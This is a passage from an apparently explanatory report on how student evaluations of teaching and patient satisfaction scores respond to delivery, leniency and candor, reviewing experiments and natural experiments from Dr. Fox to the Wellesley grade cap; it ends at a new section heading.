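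These results depend heavily on the correlation. Esarey and Valdes cite a reanalysis by Uttl, White and Gonzalez that put it at 0.1 at most. With a correlation of 0.1 in the same model, someone relying on the scores would pick the wrong teacher about 47% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin.

The errors in the simulation come from lasting influences on ratings that have nothing to do with teaching, such as a teacher's looks or personality, so collecting more ratings would not remove them. Small classes add errors due to chance. If nine students reply on a five-point scale and ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, the standard error is a third of a point. One student who gives a 1 instead of a 5 lowers the average by 0.44. If chance accounts for half the variation in such averages, their correlation with teaching quality falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and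 the worse of two teachers gets the higher average in 41% of comparisons.

Supporters of SETs mostly object to careless use of the numbers. University of Maine's *SETs for Administrators*, adapted from guidance by the evaluation specialist Angela Linse, tells administrators to look at the spread of answers and at patterns over time, and not to treat ratings as a proxy for learning. In *Creating Fair Student Evaluations of Teaching*, an evaluation software company's reply to the simulation, Li advises universities never to rely on SETs alone. Esarey and Valdes agree. If a university averaged four measures, each with a correlation of 0.4 with quality and with independent errors, the combined correlation would be about 0.66, and the share of wrong choices would fall from 37% to 27%.

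### What a few refusals could cost

Of the 50 patients who rate the clinician, 40 would normally answer "very good", giving her a top-box score of 80%. If she refuses requests from three of those 40 and each answers "good" instead, her score falls to 74%. She then drops from the middle of her peers to about the 7th percentile if their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, or to about the 19th if the standard deviation is 6.9 points.

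Her top-box score would be the same 74% if these three patients were furious and answered "very poor". On Press Ganey's 0-to-100 average, where "good" is worth 75, three mildly displeased patients lower her score by 1.5 points and three furious ones lower it by 6. Linear scoring therefore protects a doctor who refuses tactfully, though percentile ranking can undo part of that protection, because a drop of a point or two can move her down many places. This assumes that patients do mark doctors down for refusing.

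Luck also makes it hard for her to learn from her scores. A six-point drop could come from three refusals or from chance, and if she remembers the refusals, she may blame them and start giving in to requests for no good reason.

### How Medicare scores hospitals now

Many of these problems shrink when the survey compares hospitals using a year of pooled replies. If a hospital has 1,000 replies and a top-box rate of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points. The emergency department study also found that scores for facilities were more valid than scores for individual physicians, according to GW School of Medicine and Health Sciences' *Major Measurement Issues Found in Emergency Department Patient Experience Data*.

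For the HCAHPS star ratings of October 2026, CMS pooled surveys of patients who left the hospital in 2025, and gave no star rating to hospitals with fewer than 100 completed surveys. It calculated linear scores on 11 measures and adjusted them for patient mix and for whether people answered by mail, phone or web. An algorithm then divided the hospitals into five groups based on gaps between their scores, so no fixed share of hospitals had to get one star.

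The scores are still bunched together. For communication with nurses, a score below 87 earns one star and a score of 94 or more earns five. If patients answered only "always" or "usually", a hospital with 18% "usually" answers would get five stars, and a hospital with 42% would get one star.

Medicare's overall hospital star rating, which combines patient experience with other quality measures, also switched to linear scores for patient experience in 2026, according to NRC Health's *CAHPS Insider* (2026). Hospital payments under value-based purchasing still depend on top-box scores.

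Larger samples reduce random error in the scores, but they do not remove any penalty for candor. If refusing patients' requests does lower ratings, an average over 1,000 patients will show the effect more clearly than an average over 50, and an employer who pays for high scores will more consistently reward clinicians who give in.

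## Experiments: do raters reward delivery and good news over substance?

In an experiment, researchers can separate what professionals say from how they say it. They can have one teacher give the same lecture in two styles, or one doctor deliver two messages in the same style, then compare the ratings.

### A lecture about nothing

The best-known experiment used only one version of a lecture, so it varied neither delivery nor substance. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him a fictitious biography as "Dr. Fox" and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as full of contradictions, meaningless words and irrelevant humor. It lasted an hour, followed by half an hour of discussion, and was given to three audiences totaling 55 psychiatrists, psychologists,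 social workers, educators and administrators. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them had noticed that it was nonsense.

This result is weaker than it sounds, though critics of student evaluations have cited it for decades. Every audience heard nonsense, so we don't know whether they would have rated a sensible lecture higher. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), the researchers hypothesized that experienced students could "feel satisfied that they have learned" from a meaningless talk. But people can enjoy a talk and call it clear without thinking they learned anything from it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and ruled out "educational seduction", the idea that the speaker had fooled his listeners into believing they had learned something significant.

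Ware and Williams ran a better test in 1975, and Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints their summary. They showed 207 students lectures that varied in how expressive the lecturer was and how much material was covered. The students rated the lectures and took a 26-question test. They gave expressive lectures higher ratings but also did better on the test after watching them, so they were partly rewarding something useful.

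However, the ratings were a poor guide to content. Students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more material when the lecturer was dull, but the amount of material made no difference to a lively lecturer's ratings. Students generally learned more from the lectures that covered more.

### Fluent and halting versions of one explanation

Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor explained a scientific concept. The videos differed only in delivery. In the fluent version the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the halting version the instructor slumped, looked away and stumbled through the notes.

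Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, but Times Higher Education reported that they barely outperformed the others on a test. They also rated the fluent instructor higher on questions from ordinary teaching evaluations, such as how prepared and effective the instructor was. In a second experiment, students received the script to study after the video. Those who had seen the fluent version did not spend significantly more or less time studying the script, so there was no clear sign that false confidence made them study less.

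BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) points out that the lecture was very brief. Over a semester, students of a fumbling lecturer might stop listening or skip class, and then the fluent lecturer would deserve the higher ratings. Ware and Williams's test results suggest this worry is reasonable. Still, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues also found a gap between confidence and learning, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

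### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

The fluent instructor got more credit than the teaching deserved but did students no harm. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found that students preferred the teaching that taught them less, which is a more serious problem.

The experiment took place in the twelfth week of two introductory physics courses at Harvard, with 149 students. The researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two class meetings. In the first meeting, on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other had an active class. In the second, on fluids, the groups swapped. Both formats used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first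 tried the problems in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then saw the same solutions.

After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests had not seen the slides, and the instructors had not seen the tests. Test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but students' ratings of their own learning were 0.56 standard deviations lower.

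If both measures follow a bell curve, a student who would be average after the lecture would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group's test scores after the active class. She would be at only about the 29th percentile of that group in how much she felt she had learned. Students also rated the quality of teaching higher in the lectures, and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way.

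The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. None complained about group work, which teachers usually expect students to dislike. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort as a sign that they were learning badly. A student who attempts a problem before seeing the solution finds out what she doesn't understand, which is useful but unwelcome, like a candid comment on an essay. After a smooth lecture, she can go on believing that she could have solved the problem herself.

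Unlike the Harvard students, the medical students in another randomized comparison, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they had learned more in active sessions than in lectures. They already had degrees and a year of medical school behind them, so they may have been better at judging their own progress. At Harvard, too, the feeling of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who started out knowing more physics. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of students in ordinary courses, found a gap in the same direction as Harvard's. About 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, though those courses may have differed in other ways too.

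Explaining the problem to students may reduce it. In a separate course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester describing the evidence for active learning and warning students that their sense of how much they are learning can be wrong. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said their opinion of active learning's effectiveness had improved significantly. Some of them would probably have changed their minds anyway, but there was no comparison group to show how many. The two-class experiment also can't show how students would have rated either method after a whole course.

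### Cookies

Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to teaching. In Tes' *Giving out biscuits improves teacher ratings*, one of the researchers behind a German trial describes a colleague who gave the same talk every summer and winter. His evaluations were much better in December, when he always brought chocolate.

Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, tested whether chocolate cookies could raise teaching ratings. They divided 118 medical students into 20 groups with the same lectures and course material, and gave half the groups 500 grams of cookies. Those groups rated the teaching higher. The trial did not compare learning, but since the teaching was the same, the higher ratings could hardly have reflected better teaching.

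The sample is effectively smaller than the number of students, because whole groups either got cookies or didn't, and students in a group influence each other's mood. The study is closer to a comparison of 10 groups with 10 than of 59 people with 59. If the effect is real, a strict grader might recover a few lost rating points by handing out cookies, and a dean couldn't tell from the scores.

### Bad news from an actor

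None of these experiments required a teacher to tell anyone something they didn't want to hear. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues came much closer to testing candor in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (2015). They recruited 100 patients with advanced cancer at a Houston clinic and showed each of them two videos of about four minutes.

In both videos, an actor plays a doctor talking to a woman who has had several courses of chemotherapy and is not a good candidate for more. In one, he tells her explicitly that there are no further treatment options. In the other, he makes vague remarks about possible future treatments, such as that she might have more treatment if she gets stronger. The experiment therefore compares frankness with vagueness rather than with an outright lie.

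The researchers tried to keep everything else equal. Both doctors make five empathetic statements and have the same posture. Two actors each recorded both scripts, so that a likeable face could not explain the result, and the order of the videos was random.

Patients rated each doctor's compassion on a scale from 0 (the best) to 50 (the worst). The median was 15 for the hopeful doctor and 23 for the frank one. Fifty-seven patients preferred the hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the frank one, and 21 had no preference. More troubling, 63 patients considered the hopeful doctor trustworthy even though he was vague, while only 39 considered the frank one trustworthy. Before watching the videos, the patients had shown no significant preference between optimistic and realistic messages.

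The order of the videos mattered about as much as the message. Whichever doctor came second had a median score of 14, against 23 for the one who came first (lower is better). Because the order was random, it can't explain why the hopeful doctor did better. He also did better when the researchers counted only the first video each patient saw (19 against 26). But the effect of order shows how easily something irrelevant can change such ratings.

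These patients had also heard bad news many times, and they were judging a stranger. The researchers note that patients might react differently to a doctor they have trusted for years.

A patient may later find out that the hopeful doctor was wrong. Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2018) imitated this in *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception*, in which 128 patients watched a video of a hopeful or a frank doctor and then read that the woman in it had done badly. Whichever message the doctor had given, their ratings of his compassion did not change, but their overall impression and their ratings of his professionalism got worse. The frank doctor was therefore rated lower after an outcome he had been honest about. But patients who had seen the hopeful doctor also became less likely to want him for themselves or their families. Bad outcomes may therefore remove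 some of the advantage of false hope, though only among patients who live long enough to change doctors, and usually long after they have completed the survey.

### The same odds in two tones

A doctor can also be hopeful without withholding anything. In *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis*, Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) showed videos to 220 parents in Germany whose own babies had been born very early and survived. In the videos, a doctor tells the parents of a premature baby about a severe brain hemorrhage. The baby has a 50% chance of survival and, if it survives, a 50% chance of impairment. The doctor presents these odds as chances of survival and of no impairment in one version, and as risks of death and impairment in the other.

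Although the numbers were identical, 89% of the parents preferred the optimistic version. They rated the optimistic doctor as more professional and felt better informed by him. That feeling was partly justified, because parents who heard the optimistic version first had four times the odds of remembering the survival figure correctly. But they also took the same numbers to mean a more favorable prognosis than the other parents did.

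The two experiments used nearly the same questionnaire on compassion, which allows a rough comparison. Among people rating the first video they saw, the gap between the two doctors averaged about 7 points in Houston and nearly 20 in Germany. The Houston videos changed the message but kept the doctor's manner the same, while the German videos kept the odds the same and changed the doctor's wording, tone of voice and general manner. Cancer patients in Texas and parents in Mainz differ in many ways, and the German sample left out bereaved parents, who might have resented the optimism. Still, the comparison suggests that a candid doctor can gain more from a warm manner than she loses by giving bad news.

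### Patients who wrongly expect a cure

Evidence from real patients is more worrying. In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy can extend life in such cases, usually by weeks or months, but cannot cure the disease. Interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as accurate, and 69% of lung cancer patients and 81% of colorectal cancer patients gave some other answer.

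The patients had also rated their doctors' communication on five questions taken from the CAHPS surveys. The happier patients were with the communication, the less accurate their beliefs tended to be:

| Communication score (0–100) | Lung cancer: inaccurate belief about cure | Colorectal cancer: inaccurate belief about cure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

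After adjustment for other differences between patients, those who gave a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of an inaccurate belief, compared with those who gave less than 80. One of the five questions asked how often doctors gave patients as much information as they wanted about treatments, including the benefits. Many patients were apparently satisfied with this information while misunderstanding the most important fact about their treatment. A doctor can therefore get a perfect score, even on questions about patient experience, from a patient who is mistaken about the treatment.

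Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients think better of doctors who present chemotherapy optimistically, and warn that honest oncologists may get lower ratings. Their data fit this but can't establish it, because they had no record of what any doctor said. Hopeful people might both expect a cure and rate everyone kindly. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol add that patients who say they expect a cure may be expressing a positive attitude rather than reporting what they believe about their prognosis.

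A patient's wrong belief also doesn't prove that the doctor was evasive. NHS's *Effectiveness of a Multimedia Educational Intervention* summarizes a trial that gave patients with advanced colorectal or pancreatic cancer a video and a booklet with frank information about their prognosis. Among the 186 patients in the trial, the materials changed neither expectations of a cure nor distress. If frank information often fails to change what patients expect, some of the patients in the larger study had probably heard the truth from their doctors and kept hoping.

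### Honest prognoses from real doctors

Studies that look directly at whether patients heard a prognosis are more reassuring. The largest discussed here interviewed 590 Americans whose metastatic cancer had worsened despite chemotherapy. While 71% wanted to know how long they had left, only 104 (about 18%) recalled a doctor giving them an estimate.

The 104 patients who recalled an estimate had more realistic expectations. Among patients willing to guess how long they would live, the median guess was 12 months in this group and 48 months in the rest. Half of the patients whose survival the researchers could trace died within 5.4 months. Yet patients who recalled an estimate were just as likely to have a strong relationship with their doctor, meaning that they trusted and respected the doctor, felt respected and seen as a whole person, and were comfortable asking questions. They also weren't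 significantly sadder or more anxious after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Other studies mostly had similar results. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, found four studies that examined relationships or satisfaction, and none showed harm. In one, the bond between patients and doctors was stronger three months after they had discussed survival. *First impressions*, a study of first appointments with cancer specialists, found no difference in satisfaction between patients who said the doctor had disclosed a prognosis and those who said the doctor hadn't. Patients were less satisfied when the aim of treatment was still unclear, which suggests that leaving people in doubt can itself lower satisfaction.

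These results don't necessarily overrule the Houston experiment. Doctors decide whom to tell, and they probably tell patients who ask and with whom they already get on well. Patients who took the news badly may not remember hearing it or want to discuss it with an interviewer. And a yes-or-no measure of a strong relationship could miss a small drop that would still move a doctor down a percentile ranking. The experiment avoids these problems through random assignment, but it replaces a relationship of months or years with an actor's four-minute performance.

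The most plausible interpretation is that patients think somewhat less of a stranger who gives them bad news, but that a doctor who knows the patient and picks a good time to tell them can often avoid this. That would be of little help to emergency physicians, who meet most patients only once.

### What the raters' preferences might do to professionals

In the lecture and video experiments, a script or lesson plan largely determined what the teacher or doctor said, and no one's pay depended on the ratings. So the experiments can show that people prefer fluent lectures and hopeful doctors, but not that a professional would change her advice to please them.

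There are some hints that professionals respond to displeasure. Tanco and colleagues cite research in which doctors' stated reasons for avoiding bad news included fear of being blamed and fear of destroying hope. Doctors would have those motives even without satisfaction surveys. In teaching, Deslauriers and colleagues cite a study in which a third of the instructors who tried active methods eventually went back to lecturing, and many gave student complaints as the reason. Instructors may find it easier to blame their students than to admit that active classes are a lot of work. But if their explanation is even partly true, some of them gave up a method that taught students more because the students didn't like it.

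## Random assignment and grading reforms: what teaching evaluations reward

The Harvard students who felt they had learned less from the better classes were judging only two class meetings. Most student evaluations of teaching (SETs) cover a whole course. It is hard to tell whether highly rated teachers taught their students more, because keen students may seek out popular teachers, and a teacher who sets and marks her own exam can make her students look successful by making it easy. Two institutions happened to have rules that removed most of these problems.

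### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, analyzed the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there take about 30 compulsory courses. For each course, the registrar randomly assigns them to a class of about 20 students, so they can't choose a popular professor.

All sections of introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and take the same exams at the same time. One professor marks the first exam question for every student in the course, another marks the second, and so on, so a lenient professor can't raise her own students' grades much. There are no quizzes or projects that professors mark on their own.

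If one professor's students still do consistently better than another's, the most likely reason is the teaching. The amount by which a professor raises students' results is called value added. Carrell and West estimated it for each calculus professor, first from students' results in calculus and then from the same students' results in later courses that build on it, such as Calculus II, statistics, physics and aeronautics. Even humanities majors have to take these later courses, so weak students can't drop mathematics and be missing from the data. Carrell and West treat value added in the later courses as a measure of "deep learning".

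Professors made a real but small difference on both measures. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6% of the final mark in calculus.

Professors who prepared students well for the calculus exam did not tend to prepare them well for later courses. When Carrell and West ranked the professors on each measure, the two rankings correlated at −0.68, which would suggest that professors who did better on one tended to do worse on the other. But the estimates from their statistical model imply a weaker correlation of about −0.15, and the data can't rule out zero or a positive correlation.

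On all six reported questions, including one about how much students had learned, professors with higher ratings had higher value added in calculus and lower value added in later courses. A rating one point higher for instructor effectiveness was associated with 0.54 standard deviations more value added in calculus and 0.45 less in later courses. The professor who ranked last for value added in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

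The effect on any one student was small. A rating one full point higher corresponds to later results a few hundredths of a standard deviation lower, enough to move an average student down one or two places in a group of 100. But a dean who promoted the highest-rated professors would, if anything, have been choosing slightly worse teachers.

The evidence for this is moderate. Of the six negative links with later results, three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level and three only at the looser 10% level. The six tests are also not independent, because a student who likes a professor probably gives high marks on every question.

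Some professors may help students with calculus but not with later courses because all the professors see the calculus exam in advance and can teach to it. Professors with more than three years' experience had lower value added in calculus and higher value added in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick closely to the tested material while experienced ones teach more broadly. They also mention that students with a disappointing calculus grade could work harder afterwards to make up for it, which would undermine their conclusion because a bad professor would then look good.

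### The same question in Milan

At about the same time, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, working paper 2011; later version published in a journal in 2014) independently studied Bocconi, a private university in Milan whose students mostly go on to civilian jobs. The study followed students who entered in 1998 to study management, economics, or law and management. Bocconi randomly assigned them to a new class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course had the same syllabus, and those within the same degree program also had the same exam.

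Teachers at Bocconi marked their own students' papers, which is a weakness compared with the academy, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. The researchers avoided most of the problem by measuring a teacher's effectiveness from students' grades in other courses, mostly later ones. They adjusted for students' ability and background, class size, lecture times and many other factors. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than average raised those grades by about 1.1%, which the researchers estimate was worth about 60 euros a year in a graduate's first job.

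That teacher could also expect an overall rating about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. As at the academy, teachers got higher ratings when their students did well in the teacher's own exam. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so the ratings can't have been a response to their results.

Braga and colleagues also examined whether students of bad teachers work harder later. Their estimates of teachers' effectiveness changed little when they accounted for each student's grades in all previous courses. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a student might work harder after a bad teacher even if her grade was fine.

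### Rating the effort

The Bocconi paper explains the negative link with a simple model of what students want. A teacher divides her time between real teaching, which works only if students make an effort, and drilling them for the exam, which takes none. If *μ* is the share of real teaching, then

grade = *μ* × *h*(effort) + (1 − *μ*) × drilled grade,

where *h* turns a student's effort into a grade. Students like good grades and dislike work, especially the less able ones:

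satisfaction = grade − effort² ÷ (2 × ability).

They then rate the teacher according to how satisfied they are.

Suppose a teacher who only drilled students would get everyone 24 out of 30. A demanding teacher would get an able student to 28 and a weaker one to 25, but both students would consider the extra work as bad as losing 3 points. After subtracting those points, the able student is better off with the demanding teacher (25 against 24), while the weaker student is worse off (22 against 24). The weaker student therefore gives the demanding teacher a lower rating, even though she has learned more and her grade is higher.

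If this is right, more able students should be better judges of teaching. At Bocconi, ratings matched teachers' measured effectiveness more closely in classes with more students who had scored well on the admission test. Grades also varied more under effective teachers, which the model predicts because grades depend more on effort in their classes.

In one test, students gave lower ratings if it was cold or raining on the day they filled in the questionnaire. Bad weather on one day in the last week can't have changed a term's teaching, so the ratings must partly reflect how students felt at the time.

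Ratings can also depend on the teacher's gender. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark's *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* used data from a French university where first-year students could not pick individual instructors for their small classes. Male instructors had higher average ratings in every subject. The difference was statistically significant overall, though not in any single subject.

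### Why an older review found the opposite

For decades, defenders of SETs could cite many studies in which students learned more from highly rated teachers. Most were multisection studies, in which several teachers each take one section of a course and all the students sit a common exam. Researchers correlate each section's average rating with its average exam score. In 1981, Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which he took as strong support for using ratings to judge teachers.

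Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalyzed Cohen's data and then combined 97 studies they selected. Their best estimate of the correlation between student ratings and learning was close to zero.

Much of the disagreement comes from very small studies. More than a third of the studies in Cohen's set had ten sections or fewer, and some had only five. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.28 for fifty sections. Journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to be those that found huge correlations, often by luck. Several correlations in Cohen's set were above 0.90, which is hardly credible for something as noisy as a course rating. Cohen nevertheless gave studies with five sections the same weight as those with dozens.

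The other problem is that students at most universities choose their sections. If able students prefer popular teachers, those teachers' sections will do well in the exam however good the teaching is. Only 34 of the 97 studies adjusted for what students knew or how able they were beforehand. Each step towards better evidence lowers the estimate:

| Studies included | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study bias |
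|---|---|---|
| Cohen's, all weighted equally | 0.43 | |
| Cohen's, larger studies weighted more | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that adjusted for ability or prior learning | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The margin of error on the last figure runs from −0.17 to 0.07. When Uttl and colleagues left out two small studies with strongly negative correlations, the average was still −0.05.

The correction for small-study bias is a statistical guess, now based on 34 studies, about what a very large study would have found. Some well-designed research has also found a positive link between learning and ratings. In their University of Oregon honors thesis, *Teaching, Learning, and Achievement*, Ancell and Wu (2017) cite work by Beleche, Fairris and Marks on a course where all students took a common test before and after, and a team of instructors marked the final test. Students who had learned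 more gave higher ratings, though the link was small.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Multisection studies use the exam at the end of the same course, and at the academy and Bocconi, too, higher ratings went with better results in the teacher's own course. The negative links appeared only when researchers looked at other courses, which few universities can do reliably. It is therefore well established that ratings are a poor guide to lasting learning, but less certain that teachers get lower ratings for producing it, because that evidence comes mainly from two institutions, one of them a military academy.

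### Three reasons why high grades and high ratings go together

The teacher who gave a D to an essay that lacked evidence would probably worry more about an angry student than about later courses. Teachers who give higher grades tend to get better ratings. Ancell and Wu quote a review in which Feldman put the correlation between grades and ratings at 0.10 to 0.30 in most studies.

Critics usually attribute the correlation between grades and ratings to lenient grading, which they think students reward with higher ratings. But good teaching could also produce the correlation, if students who learn more earn better grades and rate their teachers higher for it. So could students' initial interest in the subject, which may lead them to work harder, get better grades and enjoy the course more, whoever teaches it. Only the leniency explanation implies that a teacher could get better ratings by changing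 nothing except the grades.

Greenwald and Gillmore argued in 1997 that leniency was an important part of the answer. Ancell and Wu report the pair's estimate that a University of Washington teacher who moved from one standard deviation below the average grade to one above should rise by about one standard deviation in the ratings. For an otherwise average teacher, that would mean going from roughly the 31st percentile to the 69th. Greenwald and Gillmore still wanted to keep ratings. Their title calls leniency a "removable contaminant", which a university could correct for statistically.

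Marsh and Dunkin had reviewed the evidence five years earlier and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that it clearly supported the explanations based on learning and on students' characteristics. Some experiments had found that lenient grading raised ratings, but the effects were weak and inconsistent, and a few may have come from students' anger at getting lower grades than researchers had led them to expect.

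Ancell and Wu found the usual pattern at Oregon. When a class's average grade was one point higher, say a B instead of a C, its rating was 0.18 to 0.32 points higher on a five-point scale, depending on the question. That is a large difference when the average rating is already above 4.1. They say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their data may also understate the role of leniency, because the university withheld grades for more than half of the classes for privacy reasons. These included classes where nearly everyone got the same grade, some of which were probably the most lenient.

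They also compared ratings with students' progress from one course to the next. Only one of the seven questions, about the instructor's overall quality, had a statistically significant positive link with how well students did later. Students who had rated their instructor's use of class time highly tended to do worse later. But Oregon students choose their teachers, so this is much weaker evidence than the studies with random assignment.

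### Wellesley makes grades tougher

To isolate the effect of lenient grading, researchers need grades to change for a reason unrelated to teaching. In the fall of 2004, Wellesley College, a small, selective women's college near Boston, decided that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Professors with an exceptional class could write to the administration to explain a higher average.

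*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares changes in departments that had to lower their grades to meet the cap with changes in departments that were already below it. Economics, mathematics and most sciences were already below the cap, while most of the humanities and the other social sciences had to lower their grades. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the cap.

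Average grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to the others. Professors mostly gave fewer As and more Bs, while very low grades barely increased. Professors' ratings fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, from an average of 3.41. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 percentage points, from about 61%, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5% to just over 7%.

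This is the best evidence that tougher grading itself lowers teachers' ratings. The professors had not suddenly become worse, and students in the affected courses had much the same entrance test scores as before. Nearly all students submitted evaluations, so the fall could not have come from angry students being more likely to reply. Wellesley gave students prompt access to their grades only if they submitted an evaluation, so they rated their professors before seeing final grades. They must have been reacting to marks during the semester or to the grades they expected.

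Ratings at Wellesley fell by about 0.65 points for each one-point drop in grades, at least twice the figure from Oregon, even though Wellesley's rating scale was shorter. One plausible reason is that Wellesley students knew about the cap and resented it. They could also see that other departments had not tightened their grading. A professor who had always been strict might not provoke the same reaction.

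Even at Wellesley's rate, a single candid grade lowers a teacher's rating only slightly. In a class of 20, giving one student a final grade of D instead of B lowers the class average by 0.1 grade points and might lower the teacher's rating by 0.06 points. Grading everyone a third of a letter lower, from a B+ to a B, might lower the rating by about 0.2. Ancell and Wu think a tenure committee at Oregon would notice a difference of 0.3.

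A cap is also a crude way to make grades more candid. A professor with an unusually good class has to write a letter or give some students lower grades than they deserve, and a professor with a weak class can still give everyone a B+.

### Do teachers raise grades to please students?

Wellesley's students gave professors lower ratings for tougher grading, but this doesn't show that professors had earlier raised grades to get better ratings. Butcher and colleagues attribute that theory to some observers and did not test it.

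Average grades at American universities rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to 3.0 in 2006, and student evaluations of teaching (SETs) spread widely in the late 1960s and early 1970s. This timing is consistent with SETs helping to raise grades, but many other changes in universities over those 46 years could also explain the rise.

People who work in universities often say that teachers give in to pressure from student evaluations. In *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You Think*, the mathematician Keith Devlin, who spent eight years as a dean, says that evaluations encourage younger instructors to "teach to the evaluation". *The toughest fight on campus might be against grade inflation*, a 2014 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says that many instructors, especially those without tenure, are afraid to give students the grades they deserve. Both claims are believable,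 but neither comes with data, and a dean who reads evaluations can only guess what teachers were thinking when they graded.

If teachers without job security try to please their students, they should get better ratings than teachers who have it. At Oregon, non-tenure-track instructors scored slightly higher on six of the seven questions, by 0.02 to 0.06 points. But they may have scored higher because they taught better. Ancell and Wu cite research by Figlio, Schapiro and Soter at Northwestern University, which found that first-semester students who took a course with a non-tenure-track instructor did better in later courses than those taught by tenured or tenure-track professors.

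Teachers also have reasons to grade generously that are unrelated to ratings. At Wellesley, enrollment in the affected courses fell by about 19% relative to other departments, and the number of majors in those subjects fell by about 30%. A small department that loses that many students may lose teaching positions. Cornell University began publishing the median grade of each course in 1996 to make grades more informative. More students then chose lenient courses, which made average grades rise faster. Butcher and colleagues add that a low grade can feel more personal in a small humanities class than in a science class, and that it is harder to show a student why an argument fails than why a mathematics answer is wrong.

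The theory that ratings cause grade inflation is therefore plausible but unproven. A good test would be to study a university that stopped using ratings in promotion decisions and changed nothing else. If the theory is right, grades there should stop rising, or rise more slowly than at similar universities.

### What generous grades cost students

Grimoire Manor's *Will Grade Caps Improve Student Learning?*, a blog post by a professor, points out that grades can rise without students learning less, and finds the evidence for grade inflation much clearer than the evidence for a decline in learning. Inflated grades may still harm students by hiding how well they are doing or by giving them less reason to work.

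After the Wellesley cap, Black students' grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points, twice the average drop, and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores fell by 0.30. Generous grading had hidden some differences in performance, because weaker work is hard to distinguish from stronger work when almost everyone gets an A or A−. The college tends to put academic support where it sees gaps in grades, so some students may have gone without help because their grades looked fine. Butcher and colleagues also consider whether the extra pressure over grades made some students perform worse, in which case the cap would have caused part of the wider gaps.

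In the fall of 2014, Wellesley also made all first-semester courses pass/fail, but instructors kept recording letter grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana studied the policy in *Making the (Letter) Grade* (2024). According to the working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They deserve at least a “pass” for this one* (2022), the recorded grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23% of a standard deviation. The researchers considered other causes, such as students choosing harder courses, and concluded that the drop was consistent with students making less effort.

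Pass/fail grading is an extreme case because it makes all passing work look the same. Ordinary grade inflation still rewards harder work somewhat, so its effect on effort is probably smaller. The pass/fail policy also had a benefit, since it led first-semester students to try more science and mathematics courses, where grades are lower, though they did not take more of them in later semesters.

Generous grades can also keep students in a subject. Owen found that getting the higher of two neighboring grades in introductory economics, such as an A− instead of a B+, made students 2.6 percentage points more likely to take the next course. It also made them 2.4 points more likely to major in business, the best-paid major at that university. The higher grade can help a capable student who would otherwise give up too early. But a student who stays in a subject that doesn't suit her may find out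 only when the courses get harder, long after she has rated the teacher who gave her the grade.

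## What happens to clinicians' ratings when they decline requests

At Wellesley, stricter grading lowered ratings across whole departments. In medicine, researchers can study individual visits in which a patient asked for something and the doctor said no.

### Seven kinds of request at one clinic

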